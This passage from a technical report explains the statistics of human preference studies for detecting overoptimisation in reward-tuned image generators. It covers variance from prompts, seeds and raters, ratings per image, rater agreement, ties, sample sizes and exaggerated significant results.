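Wang separated the two kinds of noise much more thoroughly for language models, using results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, the noise from variation between repeated answers to the same question usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers, so the questions contributed less than a quarter as much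 variance. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 software tasks, the standard error from the questions was about one sixth of that from the answers.

Wang's explanation is that language models are trained on similar data by similar methods, so they tend to do badly on the same questions, and the difficulty cancels out when two models are compared. A tuned image generator starts as a copy of the original, so the two should be even more alike. This is a good reason to expect a small prompt variance, at least early in tuning.

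The table shows how much this would matter for two studies with 2,400 votes each. One uses 200 prompts, with four pairs per prompt and three votes per pair. The other uses 2,400 prompts with one vote per prompt. In both, rater noise is 0.12 and each vote comes from a different person.

| Prompt variance | Seed variance | Minimum detectable margin, 200 prompts | Minimum detectable margin, 2,400 prompts |
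|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 0.1265 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| 0.026 | 0.104 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| 0.104 | 0.026 | 0.069 | 0.029 |

The first row uses Wang's ratio for the two related training runs. The second uses a ratio of one to four, the upper end for MATH500, and the last row reverses that ratio. The study with 2,400 prompts has the same precision in every row because each of its votes contains all three sources of variation. An evaluator who can use a new prompt for every vote doesn't need to know the split to plan for an average margin.

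Wang's ratios may not apply to reward-tuned image generators, because the split of noise between questions and repeated answers in language models depends on how random the answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, repeated answers contributed most of the noise at a high temperature, the setting that makes answers more random. At a low temperature, the choice of questions contributed most, while the total noise stayed about the same. Reward tuning could have an effect similar to lowering the temperature if it makes the images for each prompt more alike.

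The split between prompt and seed variance also depends on the kind of damage. In one test, Li and colleagues told the critic to describe every scene as lit by a warm sunset. After tuning with one of the methods they compared, 99.6% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had sunset light, up from 2.2%. Changing the seed makes almost no difference to this kind of damage, though whether people mind the sunset depends on the prompt and the rater. A duplicated limb may appear with one seed but not another, which would give a much larger seed variance. The split could therefore change during a single tuning run as one kind of fault becomes more common than another.

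Wang's data also all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang notes that the findings may not generalise to other evaluations. People comparing two images are often choosing between two acceptable pictures. None of the studies described here separates prompt variance from seed variance in human judgments of a reward-tuned generator, so an evaluator who needs the two values has to measure them.

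### Estimating both components from a pilot

A pilot study needs at least two image pairs for each prompt, made with different seeds. At least some pairs also need two ratings, to separate seed variance from rater noise. In an invented example, an evaluator draws 300 prompts, makes two pairs for each, and shows every pair to two people, so that 1,200 people cast one vote each. The tuned model wins 630 votes, or 52.5%. The evaluator then counts how often two votes disagree.

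| Two votes on | Comparisons | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same image pair | 600 | 144 | 24% |
| Different pairs for the same prompt | 1,200 | 480 | 40% |
| Different prompts | – | – | 49.9% |

The last share follows from the win rate, since two unrelated votes disagree with probability 2 × 0.525 × 0.475.

Half of each share is the variance that the two votes do not have in common. Votes on the same pair differ only because of rater noise, so the rater variance is 0.24/2 = 0.12. Votes on different pairs for the same prompt also differ because of the seed, so the seed variance is 0.40/2 − 0.12 = 0.08. Votes on different prompts differ because of the prompt as well, so the prompt variance is 0.499/2 − 0.12 − 0.08, or about 0.049.

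The estimate of the prompt variance is not very precise, with a standard error of about 0.011 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.07. With 30 prompts instead of 300, the standard error would be about 0.034, and the evaluator could not tell a prompt variance of 0.05 from zero. If the evaluator doesn't need to separate seed variance from rater variance, a design with 600 prompts, two pairs per prompt and one vote per pair needs the same number of votes and estimates the prompt variance slightly better.

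The variance of the win rates for each prompt overstates the prompt variance, because each win rate also contains seed variance and rater noise. In this pilot, where each win rate comes from only four votes, it would be about 0.12, more than twice the right answer. Adding prompts does not remove the bias. Wang tested the equivalent calculation on MATH500 with five answers per question and found a typical error of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the contribution of the variation within prompts corrects the bias, and the calculation from disagreements does this automatically. When the true prompt variance is small, the corrected estimate can come out negative by chance. A negative estimate means that the pilot was too small to measure the prompt variance, not that all prompts have the same margin.

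If one person judged both pairs for a prompt, the calculation would count that person's tastes as prompt variance.

Automatic scores can't replace the human votes in this calculation. They may help check whether the tuned model's images vary a lot between seeds. But the reward models described earlier often miss faults that people notice, so the prompt and seed variances of their scores may be quite different from those of the votes.

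### Using the same seed for both generators

Evaluators often give both generators the same starting noise for each pair of images. The noise influences the layout, so a lightly tuned model may produce almost the same composition as the original. If a seed leads to a poor composition in both images, neither model gains an advantage. Sharing noise doesn't favour either model if every pair gets a fresh seed, because each image is still a fair sample of its model's output.

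Using the same seeds for both models reduces the variance of the difference between their automatic scores. With human votes, it makes a given improvement produce a win rate further from one half, because raters no longer have to compare pictures that differ by chance in layout as well as in quality. The variance of a single vote stays close to 0.25 whenever the win rate is near one half, whether or not the models share seeds.

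For example, suppose that the tuned model's images are better by 0.1 on some scale of quality, and that rater noise has a standard deviation of 1 on that scale. If the two models use different seeds, luck adds more noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both kinds of noise follow a normal distribution, the tuned model wins 52.8% of votes. If sharing the seed removed the luck entirely, it would win 54.0%. Its margin over 50% would rise from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, which roughly halves the number of votes needed to detect it.

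How much of this benefit remains after tuning depends on how much the tuning has changed the model. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence, although they steered the model during generation instead of tuning it. They took 500 pairs of seeds, each with one success and one failure on the same prompt, and generated the images again with steering and the same starting noise. The steered model succeeded with 83.3% of the seeds that had succeeded before and 72.0% of those that had failed. The correlation between success before and after steering is therefore only about 0.14, so sharing the noise would have reduced the variance of the comparison by about an eighth. Light tuning might preserve much more of the composition than this rather strong steering did. The results of Li and colleagues are a reason to use the same batch size and numerical precision for both models, since changing these alters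 the images even when the seed and the model stay the same.

As the benefit of sharing seeds disappears, an evaluator who follows several checkpoints of one tuning run could also mistake the change for the start of overoptimisation. In the example, the win rate would fall from 54.0% to 52.8% if the tuned model's compositions gradually stopped matching the original's, even if average quality stayed the same. Using different seeds for the two models throughout avoids this problem, but loses the smaller error that shared seeds give early in the run. Alternatively, the evaluator can make images from two seeds with both models and show raters some pairs with matching seeds and some with the seeds swapped. This requires no extra images, and the difference between the two win rates at each checkpoint shows whether sharing the seed still helps.

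## How many ratings each image needs and what they cost

Having a second person rate the same image pair reduces the variance from disagreement between raters, but not the variance from the prompt and the seed. With the variance components from the earlier examples (0.05 for prompts, 0.08 for seeds and 0.12 for raters), a single vote has a variance of 0.25. The average of two people's votes on one pair has a variance of 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.12/2 = 0.19, so the two votes give as much precision as 0.25/0.19, or about 1.3, votes on separate prompts. A third rating raises this to about 1.5, and more ratings cannot raise it above about 1.9. The allocation rule therefore gives each pair one rating when ratings are the main expense. Some studies recommend dozens of ratings per item, mostly because they estimate something other than a win rate.

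### What agreement between raters measures

Researchers usually report rater noise as Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement about the same item to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the invented pilot study, votes on the same pair disagreed 24% of the time and unrelated votes 49.9% of the time, so alpha would be 1 − 0.24/0.499 = 0.52. For two-way votes, R ratings of one pair are worth about

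R / (1 + (R − 1) × α)

independent votes. Two ratings are worth 1.8 votes if alpha is 0.1, but only 1.1 if alpha is 0.8. Repeat ratings are therefore most useful when people disagree a lot, though even then a vote on a new prompt is worth more.

Published evaluations rarely give the figures needed for this calculation. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found human evaluations in 20 of them. Four of the 20 stated how many people rated each image, and none reported a measure of agreement between raters.

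Better raters, like shared seeds, help by moving the win rate further from one half. A high alpha does not make an average of single votes more precise, because a near-even vote has a variance of about 0.25 however much people agree. If 20% of votes are random clicks and the true margin among attentive people is 0.05, the measured margin is 0.04, and the evaluator needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many votes to detect it. Repeat ratings from the same crowd would make the estimate of 0.04 more precise but would not move it closer to 0.05.

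Otani and colleagues saw an effect of this kind when they tested ways of selecting workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each group rated an equal mix of real photographs and Stable Diffusion images. Workers who only had to be adults with a long record of approved tasks took a median of 12 seconds per task, and their alpha was 0.11 for fidelity and 0.10 for alignment. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" status took 25 seconds, and their alpha was 0.53 and 0.44. On fidelity, the first group scored the photographs only 0.97 points above the generated images, compared with 1.93 points for the Masters. If the scores vary about equally in both groups, a gap half as large takes four times as many ratings to detect.

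### The wording of the question

The same researchers compared two versions of their questions on 200 images, again half of them photographs. One version used the usual labels of a five-point scale, and the other described each answer more specifically. With the specific version, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment.

The fidelity result is weaker evidence for careful wording than it seems, because the question changed from asking about general quality to asking whether the image looked real or AI-generated. Since half the images were real photographs, the new question often had an obvious answer. The alignment question kept its meaning and only gained more precise quantities, so that increase is better evidence. Evaluators looking for overoptimisation should also be wary of replacing a hard question with an easier one, because people may agree that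 a glossy, over-saturated landscape looks artificial and still disagree about whether they like it.

Alpha also depends on the images. In the main study, the alphas for fidelity and alignment were 0.41 and 0.48 on COCO captions but 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench. Otani and colleagues suggest that DrawBench's difficult prompts are harder to judge. Alpha was probably also higher on COCO because only those ratings included real photographs. Photographs are easy to tell from the output of 2022 generators, and removing easy items lowers alpha even if raters are just as careful. A comparison between a tuned generator and its close predecessor should have a low alpha for the same reason, so a low value there doesn't show that the raters were inattentive.

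### Sixty ratings on thirteen captions

Otani and colleagues also tested how the number of ratings per image affects the result. For each of 13 COCO captions, they collected 60 ratings of the real photograph and 60 of a Stable Diffusion image. They then drew a smaller number of ratings per image at random, computed the difference between the average scores of the photographs and the Stable Diffusion images, and repeated this 500 times. With few ratings per image, the difference was unstable, and Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than the photographs on alignment.

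The 13 captions and their images were the same in every repetition, so this experiment isolates rater noise. It shows that a few ratings on each of 13 prompts are not enough, but not that more ratings on the same prompts would fix the problem. With the variance components used above, a two-way comparison with 60 votes on each of 13 pairs would have a standard error of 0.10. Spreading the same 780 votes over 780 prompts would reduce it to 0.018.

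For studies that can't afford many ratings, Otani and colleagues suggest trusting only gaps of more than 0.5 points on the five-point scale. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms when comparing very different generators. But a study that followed it would disregard the 0.18-point gap in alignment between LAFITE and CogView2 in their own COCO results, and would probably miss most changes between two checkpoints of one tuning run.

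### Four ways of asking about the same images

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, studied the rating method on a much larger scale. They generated images with four models for about 2,000 prompts and collected about 108,000 answers. Raters judged how well the images matched the prompts, using four templates: a score on a scale, a judgment on each word of the prompt, a set of questions about the parts of the prompt, and a side-by-side choice between two models.

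Alpha was between 0.56 and 0.82 for the three templates that show one image at a time, apart from one value of 0.36. It was below 0.5 in six of twelve comparisons for the side-by-side template. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the side-by-side template is less reliable for the same number of annotators.

That conclusion doesn't mean that side-by-side votes are worse at detecting a difference between models. When two models both draw a prompt well, raters have little reason to prefer either image, so their votes split, even though they might agree closely that both images deserve a high score. Alpha for single images reflects how easily people can tell good images from bad ones across the whole collection, while alpha for pairs reflects how consistently they prefer one of two images that may be almost equally good. Neither value gives the statistical power of the comparison between models.

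The side-by-side values, which averaged 0.45 on one half of the prompts and 0.49 on the other, are useful for planning. If we treat the answers as two-way votes, these values imply rater noise of about 0.13 to 0.14, close to the 0.12 in the examples. A real study of overoptimisation could have more rater noise, because people may disagree more about general preference than about how well an image matches the prompt, and more about two checkpoints of one generator than about four separate models.

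Wiles and colleagues also looked for prompts that people judge consistently. They kept a prompt only if disagreement stayed below half of the maximum for every model on all three single-image templates, and removed prompts for which every score was "unsure". This left 531 of the roughly 1,000 prompts in one half and 725 of roughly 1,000 in the other. The average side-by-side alpha rose only from 0.45 to 0.47 on the first subset and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the second.

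This selection does more harm than good when the aim is to detect overoptimisation. It discards between a quarter and a half of the prompts, and Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be meaningful. Their example of a prompt that is hard to judge is "a futuristic sculpture". It leaves the style open, so the images can drift towards anime or conventional prettiness.

The choice of template also changed the results. On one half of the prompts, the Imagen model had the lowest average score when raters used the scale, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest when they answered questions about parts of the prompt. More ratings with either template would make that template's ranking more certain, but would not show which ranking matters to users.

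### How many annotators until reliability levels off

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) matched the rating method to the fault raters were looking for. Six professional annotators, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, rated images from three recent models. The table shows how well the annotators agreed. Each row compares methods tested on the same 30 prompts.

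| What raters judged | Usual method | Alpha | Adapted method | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual artefacts | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | Paint over the faulty regions | 0.82 |
| Rendered text | Yes or no | 0.63 | Mark each word | 0.89 |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Yes or no, with an "unsure" option | 0.47 | Score similarity to reference images | 0.64 |

The reference images helped mainly because people often didn't know what they were supposed to recognise. Annotators answering the same yes-or-no question chose "unsure" 63% of the time without reference images and 2.5% of the time with three.

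Eldesokey and colleagues began with 20 prompts per skill, but their reliability statistics stabilised only at 30, where the confidence intervals of competing methods also separated clearly. Reliability levelled off at four to five annotators. These numbers apply to the reliability of rating protocols, not to detecting differences between models. Thirty prompts can reveal the gap between an alpha of 0.39 and one of 0.82 because it is very large. With the variance components used here, 30 prompts with one pair and six votes each would have a minimum detectable margin of about 0.20 (a 70% win rate), even ignoring the annotators' overall leanings.

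Alpha also levels off partly because of the method. Eldesokey and colleagues recalculated it for smaller groups drawn from the same six annotators. Any two groups of five share at least four members, so their results are bound to be similar. With six other annotators, alpha might have levelled off at a different value.

The painting method can be reliable and still miss a fault. Its score is based on the share of pixels that annotators mark as faulty, and a hand with six fingers may cover only one or two percent of a picture, so a generator could spoil many hands and lose very little. In the final evaluation, all four models had artefact scores between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1. Eldesokey and colleagues take this as a sign that recent systems have largely closed the gap in suppressing artefacts, but scores this high don't rule out small faults. A developer checking for duplicated limbs would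 do better to count the images with any marked region and use the painted areas to find the faults.

### Why studies disagree about repeat ratings

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested whether it is better to rate more items or to collect more ratings per item in machine translation. Three professional translators had rated each of 181 documents as translated by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The researchers used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, and measured how often a second study agreed with the first on the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. With the total number of ratings fixed, rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

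The allocation rule for win rates predicts this, because each system's result is also an average, in this case over documents. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that the result could differ for a task with a different balance of noise. By the same rule, though, a second rating of the same document could at best be as useful as a rating of a new one, unless new documents were expensive.

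Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result for finding the more accurate of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories) when the labels bought to test them are sometimes wrong. Their theorem favours buying a single label on more items over the common practice of buying several labels per item and keeping the majority answer. A label helps to choose between the classifiers only where their answers differ, and there it matches one or the other, like a vote in a comparison of two images. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, point out that the result holds for sufficiently large budgets and under particular assumptions.

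In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated ratings based on datasets of offensive and toxic text and compared a near-perfect model with a slightly distorted copy. For one of their main measures, 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each to give a significant result. With a fixed total budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could be better than collecting fewer.

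That measure is the mean absolute error. For each item, the evaluator averages the model's responses, averages the human responses, and takes the distance between the two averages. Distances can't be negative, so noise in them doesn't cancel out when they are averaged over items. If both averages come from only a few responses, even a perfect model appears to differ from humans, which makes real differences harder to detect.

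Suppose responses to an item are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the distorted model's responses are 0.1 too high on every item. With one response per item from each model and from the human raters, the distorted model's mean absolute error is on average 0.014 larger than the perfect model's. With 25 responses from each, it is 0.057 larger. More items would give a more precise estimate of the 0.014 but would not increase it. If the evaluator instead subtracted one model's average rating from the other's, the expected difference would be 0.1 with any number of responses per item.

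Homan and colleagues found that having more items was better for a different measure, the number of items on which one model comes closer to the human average than the other. This count looks more like a win rate, but each "win" still depends on noisy averages. In a later study, Pandita and colleagues used a similar count. Their smallest budget that gave a significant result used 100 ratings per item on a dataset of conversations but four on a dataset of comments. The best number of ratings per item evidently depends on the dataset as well as the measure.

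| Study | Quantity estimated | Better use of extra ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Order of systems by average score | New items |
| Dorner and Hardt | Which of two classifiers is more accurate | New items |
| Homan and colleagues, mean absolute error | Distance from the average human answer on each item | Same items |
| Homan and colleagues, wins | Share of items on which one model is closer to that answer | New items |

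An earlier workshop paper, *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, reports that a reliable comparison of two similar models takes more annotators than researchers typically use. This is also true when measuring win rates, but when measuring an average margin, the extra annotators should see new prompts.

An evaluator needs repeat ratings to get a result for each image, such as the share of people who would dislike it. When votes on a pair are evenly divided, the standard error of that share is 0.16 with 10 votes and 0.05 with 100. Repeat ratings can also help locate a regression on certain prompts.

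### Averaging votes or taking the majority

Pandita and colleagues note that studies that collect three to five ratings per item commonly combine them into one answer before publishing the data. For a win rate, this throws away information and can change the result.

In a simple case, the tuned model has the same chance of winning a vote on every pair, slightly above one half. If an evaluator averages three votes per pair, they count as three independent votes. If the evaluator keeps only the majority answer, the tuned model's margin over one half grows by half, because a majority of three is more likely to favour the better model than one person is. But each pair then gives only one answer, worth 1.5², or 2.25, votes, although the evaluator paid for three. This illustrates why buying several labels and taking the majority is a poor way to choose between two classifiers.

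A more serious problem appears when the margin differs between pairs. Suppose the tuned model wins 70% of votes on 60% of the pairs and 15% of votes on the rest. Overall it wins

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48

of the votes, so people prefer the old model by a small margin. With five raters per pair, the tuned model wins the majority on 84% of the first group and 3% of the second, which is 51% of all pairs. With a very large number of raters it would win 60% of pairs. The majority answer treats a pair that nearly everyone dislikes the same as a pair that 45% of people like, so strong dislike on a minority of prompts counts for less. Overoptimisation may produce just this pattern. Evaluators should average the individual votes and publish them, with an anonymous identifier for each rater, so that others can compute both results.

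*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) analyses the loss from majority votes when fitting a classifier to labelled data. With m labels per item, using only the majority answers increases the variance of the estimates by a factor proportional to √m, compared with using all the individual labels. Items on which people split almost evenly provide most of the information, but after a majority vote with many raters, nearly all items look certain and only about one in √m remains informative. This result is more relevant to training reward models than to evaluating their results. In the simple case above, the loss for a win rate never exceeds a factor of about 1.6, however many raters vote.

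### The limit set by a small panel

High agreement within a panel does not show that other people would agree with it. The six annotators of Eldesokey and colleagues came from diverse cultural backgrounds, but all were trained in computer vision or machine learning, which may have made them unusually good at noticing artefacts. If six people rate every pair, and their overall leanings have the variance of 0.01 assumed earlier, the leanings alone produce a standard error of 0.041. The minimum detectable margin is then at least 0.11, however many prompts are used. In Otani and colleagues' study of COCO images, 148 people did an average of 101 tasks each. With 148 raters each doing an equal share of the ratings, the minimum detectable margin would be at least 0.023.

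Strict selection of raters makes this trade-off harder. Otani and colleagues found that requiring a basic skills test raised alpha for alignment from 0.26 to 0.40 but left too few workers and lengthened the study. In the main study, they also limited each person to 250 tasks so that a few fast workers could not dominate the results.

Repeating a study with the same panel would not expose the problem. In Riley and colleagues' English–Chinese data, rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating, but in their English–German data they were less stable. The English–Chinese raters tended to agree on the overall order of the systems but disagree about single documents, so a ranking based mostly on one rater's scores was much the same whichever rater it was. Riley and colleagues still recommend dividing the ratings equally and warn that a more stable ranking could be further from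 the true one.

When raters score one image at a time, it also matters which raters score which model's images. In the same simulations, having one rater score every system's translation of a document roughly doubled stability for English–German compared with assigning raters without restriction. A harsh rater then lowers all the systems' scores alike. Side-by-side comparisons of images have this advantage automatically, because each rater sees both models' images.

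### Time and pay

Workers in Otani and colleagues' COCO study rated one image per task for both fidelity and alignment. Each task paid 5 cents and took a median of 18 seconds, which comes to about $10 an hour. The 15,000 tasks cost $750 in pay and were finished in 30 hours because many people worked at the same time. DrawBench tasks took 14 seconds.

The 108,000 answers in Gecko took 2,675 hours, an average of 89 seconds each. The number of answers matches three per image on each single-image template and three per pair of models on the side-by-side template, so the average mixes quick choices with slower work such as judging a long prompt word by word. Long delays also raise an average more than a median, so the true difference in speed between the two studies is probably smaller than it looks.

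The table applies both times to studies of different sizes, with pay of $10 an hour and no platform fees.

| Judgments | Hours at 18 seconds | Pay | Hours at 89 seconds | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | $20 | 10 | $99 |
| 2,400 | 12 | $120 | 59 | $593 |
| 10,000 | 50 | $500 | 247 | $2,472 |

Most evaluations of tuned generators ask raters for a simple preference vote between two images, but both of these times come from other tasks. A short pilot would give a better estimate of the time per vote. Specialists cost much more than $10 an hour.

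With one vote per pair, an evaluator can use these times to decide whether a slower method is worthwhile. If a judgment takes 89 seconds instead of 18, the same budget pays for only a fifth as many judgments, which makes the standard error √(89/18), or 2.2, times as large. The slower method is worthwhile only if it also makes the measured margin at least 2.2 times as large, for example 0.067 instead of 0.03. By a similar calculation, careful selection of workers was worthwhile in Otani and colleagues' pilot. The Masters took about twice as long as the least selected group, so the gap they reported had to be 1.4 times as large to justify the extra time, and it was twice as large.

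## How many judgments it takes to detect a small average gain or loss

An evaluator needs about 200 independent judgments to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, but about 4,900 to distinguish a 52% win rate from 50%. Win rates tend to be closest to 50% between neighbouring checkpoints of one tuning run, where overoptimisation is hardest to see.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose that each of n votes comes from a different person and a different prompt. For win rates near one half, the standard error of the margin is 0.5/√n. As before, 80% power requires a true margin of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

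δ = 2.80 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = 1.96/δ².

The 1.96 in this result is 2.80²/4 and equals the significance threshold only by coincidence. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which gives n = 2.63/δ². *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends this version for planning.

| Win rate | Margin | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
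| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 53% | 0.03 | 2,180 | 2,919 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,567 |

Detecting a win rate of 48% takes as many judgments as detecting one of 52%. An evaluator who cares only about losses, and decides this before collecting votes, can put the whole 5% risk of a false alarm on that side. The constant for 80% power then falls from 1.96 to 1.55, so the study needs about a fifth fewer judgments, but the evaluator can no longer use it to claim a gain.

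Developers often want to show that a new checkpoint is no worse than the old one. To do this, they have to choose the largest acceptable loss, say 0.02, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference is above −0.02. A "no significant difference" result isn't enough, because a small study gives that result for almost any small loss. If the two checkpoints are equally good, an 80% chance of passing the interval check takes 4,906 votes, as many as detecting a gain of 0.02. If the new checkpoint is better by 0.02, it is 0.04 above the limit, and about 1,230 votes are enough.

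Votes that share a prompt each provide less information than votes on separate prompts. Given the variance components from the earlier examples, a study with four image pairs per prompt and three ratings per pair needs about 250 prompts and 3,000 votes to detect a 55% win rate with 80% power, compared with 785 votes if each is on a separate prompt.

### What ties do

The formula counts only votes for one model or the other. If a share t of judgments are ties, the evaluator has to collect n/(1 − t) judgments to get n such votes. Lee analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots, and found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models. Among pairs with margins of at most 0.10, which need the most votes to tell apart, the rate was 21.1%. At that rate, detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes 1,332 judgments, compared with 1,051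 if there were no ties.

Some evaluators count a tie as half a vote for each side instead of dropping it. This shrinks the margin and its standard error by the same proportion. Suppose the tuned model wins 420 of 1,000 judgments, loses 380 and ties 200. Without the ties, its win rate is 0.025 above one half, with a standard error of 0.5/√800, or 0.0177. With half votes, the margin is 0.020 and the standard error is 0.0141. Either way, the margin is 1.41 standard errors from zero.

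Lee reports that counting ties as half votes raises the number of judgments needed for one of the closer chatbot comparisons from 186 to 300. The smaller margin alone would cause almost exactly that increase, so the calculation seems to leave out the reduction in variance that half votes also cause. The correct number would be roughly 235 judgments, including ties.

The evaluator could also remove the tie option. If people who see no difference then choose at random, their votes add noise, and the total rises to n/(1 − t)². With 21.1% ties, a 55% win rate among the remaining judgments and 80% power, the evaluation needs 1,261 judgments instead of 995. Forcing a choice helps only if people who would have called a tie still pick the better image noticeably more often than chance.

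A win rate that excludes ties can also make a rare difference look common. If 80% of votes are ties and the tuned model wins 60% of the rest, it is judged better in 12% of all votes and worse in 8%. Evaluators should report the tie rate too. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a blind human evaluation of its tuned generator that used a Good–Same–Bad score, which measures net preference and includes a category for ties.

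Studies that label images as correct or incorrect also have ties, since both images for a prompt may be correct. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, people labelled two images for each of 398 prompts, one from a reward-tuned model and one that an automatic picker chose as the best of 16 from the untuned model. The tuned model was correct 5.5 percentage points more often, a lead of 22 prompts. If every prompt had produced a winner, the tuned model's win rate would be only 52.8%, about 1.1 standard errors from an even split. But if, say, only 80 prompts had a winner, it would have won 51 of them, or 64%, and the lead would be about 2.5 standard errors.

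### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A study with little power can find a significant difference only if chance makes the difference look larger than it is. In *Manifold Drift*, one annotator compared images for 30 prompts. With 30 votes, a model must win at least 21, or 70%, to be significant at the 5% level in an exact two-sided test. If its true win rate is 55%, any significant result in its favour exaggerates its margin over 50% at least fourfold.

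The table shows what happens in studies with 400 independent votes, where an estimated margin has to exceed 0.049 to be significant.

| True margin | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 0.059 | 5.9 times | 13% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.061 | 3.1 times | 2% |
| 0.03 | 22% | 0.063 | 2.1 times | 0.4% |
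| 0.05 | 52% | 0.069 | 1.4 times | under 0.1% |
| 0.07 | 80% | 0.079 | 1.1 times | under 0.1% |

Statistically significant estimates average about 0.06 whether the true margin is 0.01 or 0.03, so readers can infer little about the true effect from an estimate's size. If the true margin is 0.01, about one significant result in eight has the wrong sign, and a developer could report a small loss as a clear gain.

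The exaggeration can also make later studies too small. Suppose the true margin is 0.03 and a first study reports 0.063. A developer who plans the next study around the reported margin would collect about 490 votes instead of 2,180. The second study would have power of about 26%, and if it detected no effect, the developer might wrongly conclude that the effect had disappeared.

For the same reason, a small pilot is a poor basis for planning. Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes, estimating the margin, and putting it into the formula. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% in 50 votes gives a margin of 0.06 and a required sample of 731. But the standard error of that margin is 0.071, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to +0.20. Two equally good models would appear to differ by 0.056 on average in a pilot of this size, and the formula would then give a required sample of about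 830 votes.

It is safer to plan for the smallest margin that would change the release decision. The pilot can still provide the tie rate and, if it is large enough, the variance components. Lee also recommends reporting a study's win rate with the smallest margin it could have detected, which helps readers interpret a result of "no difference".

### How large human preference margins are

Lee used existing votes to estimate how often comparisons are close. The votes came from Chatbot Arena; MT-Bench, where people judge chatbots' answers to a fixed set of questions; BigCodeArena, where people compare computer programs after running them; and Pick-a-Pic, where people choose between images that different generators made for the same prompt. Lee required at least 200 votes per pair of models for Chatbot Arena, but only ten per comparison for BigCodeArena and Pick-a-Pic.

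Most chatbot comparisons needed few votes to detect a difference. The median margin on Chatbot Arena was 0.321, which takes 26 votes to detect with 90% power. The table covers only comparisons with estimated margins of at most 0.10.

| Data | Comparisons | Share with margins up to 0.10 | Median margin among these | Judgments according to Lee | Judgments from 2.63/δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 pairs of models | 17.6% | 0.072 | 506 | 507 |
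| MT-Bench | 15 pairs of models | 20.0% | 0.037 | 1,878 | 1,919 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 pairs of models | 41% | 0.049 | 1,364 | 1,094 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 combinations of a prompt and a pair of models | 14.2% | 0.045 | about 1,600 | 1,297 |

The figures for Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena don't follow from Lee's formula. Taking medians can't explain the mismatch, because the required number of judgments always falls as the margin rises. The comparison with the median margin therefore also has the median requirement. At 95% power, the formula would give about 1,600 for Pick-a-Pic and 1,350 for BigCodeArena, so Lee may have used that power level by mistake. For a margin of 0.045 at 90% power, 1,300 judgments is the better figure for planning.

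The chatbot estimates are based on few comparisons. The 17.6% on Chatbot Arena represents six pairs of models, and the 20% on MT-Bench represents three. One in ten MT-Bench comparisons had a margin below 0.047, but Lee gives a 95% confidence interval for that cutoff of 0.007 to 0.230. Detecting a margin of 0.230 takes about 50 judgments, while detecting one of 0.007 takes more than 50,000.

Pick-a-Pic has many more comparisons, but some have as few as ten votes. With ten votes, the estimated margin is at most 0.10 if a model wins four, five or six of them. Two equally good models would show a larger margin about 34% of the time, and a model with a true win rate of 70% would appear this closely matched with its rival equally often. Both kinds of error affect the 14.2% figure, and the published summary doesn't show which is larger.

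Each Pick-a-Pic margin also applies to a single prompt, while an evaluation of a tuned generator estimates the average over prompts. Two generators can be nearly equal on average and still differ a lot on most prompts. If the average margin were 0.02 and the prompt variance 0.05, only about 35% of prompts would have true margins within 0.10 of zero. The 14.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often two generators are close on average. It also comes from comparing different models, which probably differ more than two checkpoints of one run.

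### Whether votes are independent

Lee concludes that correlation between votes on the same Chatbot Arena prompt is negligible, because standard errors that allow for it were almost identical to ordinary ones. But more than 99.9% of prompts occurred only once for a given pair of models, so the two standard errors would match even if votes on the same prompt always agreed.

The result therefore doesn't apply to image evaluations that reuse prompts. In the earlier example, 2,400 votes on 200 prompts gave only as much information as 625 independent votes. The test also doesn't account for several votes by the same person, whose tastes may affect all of them.

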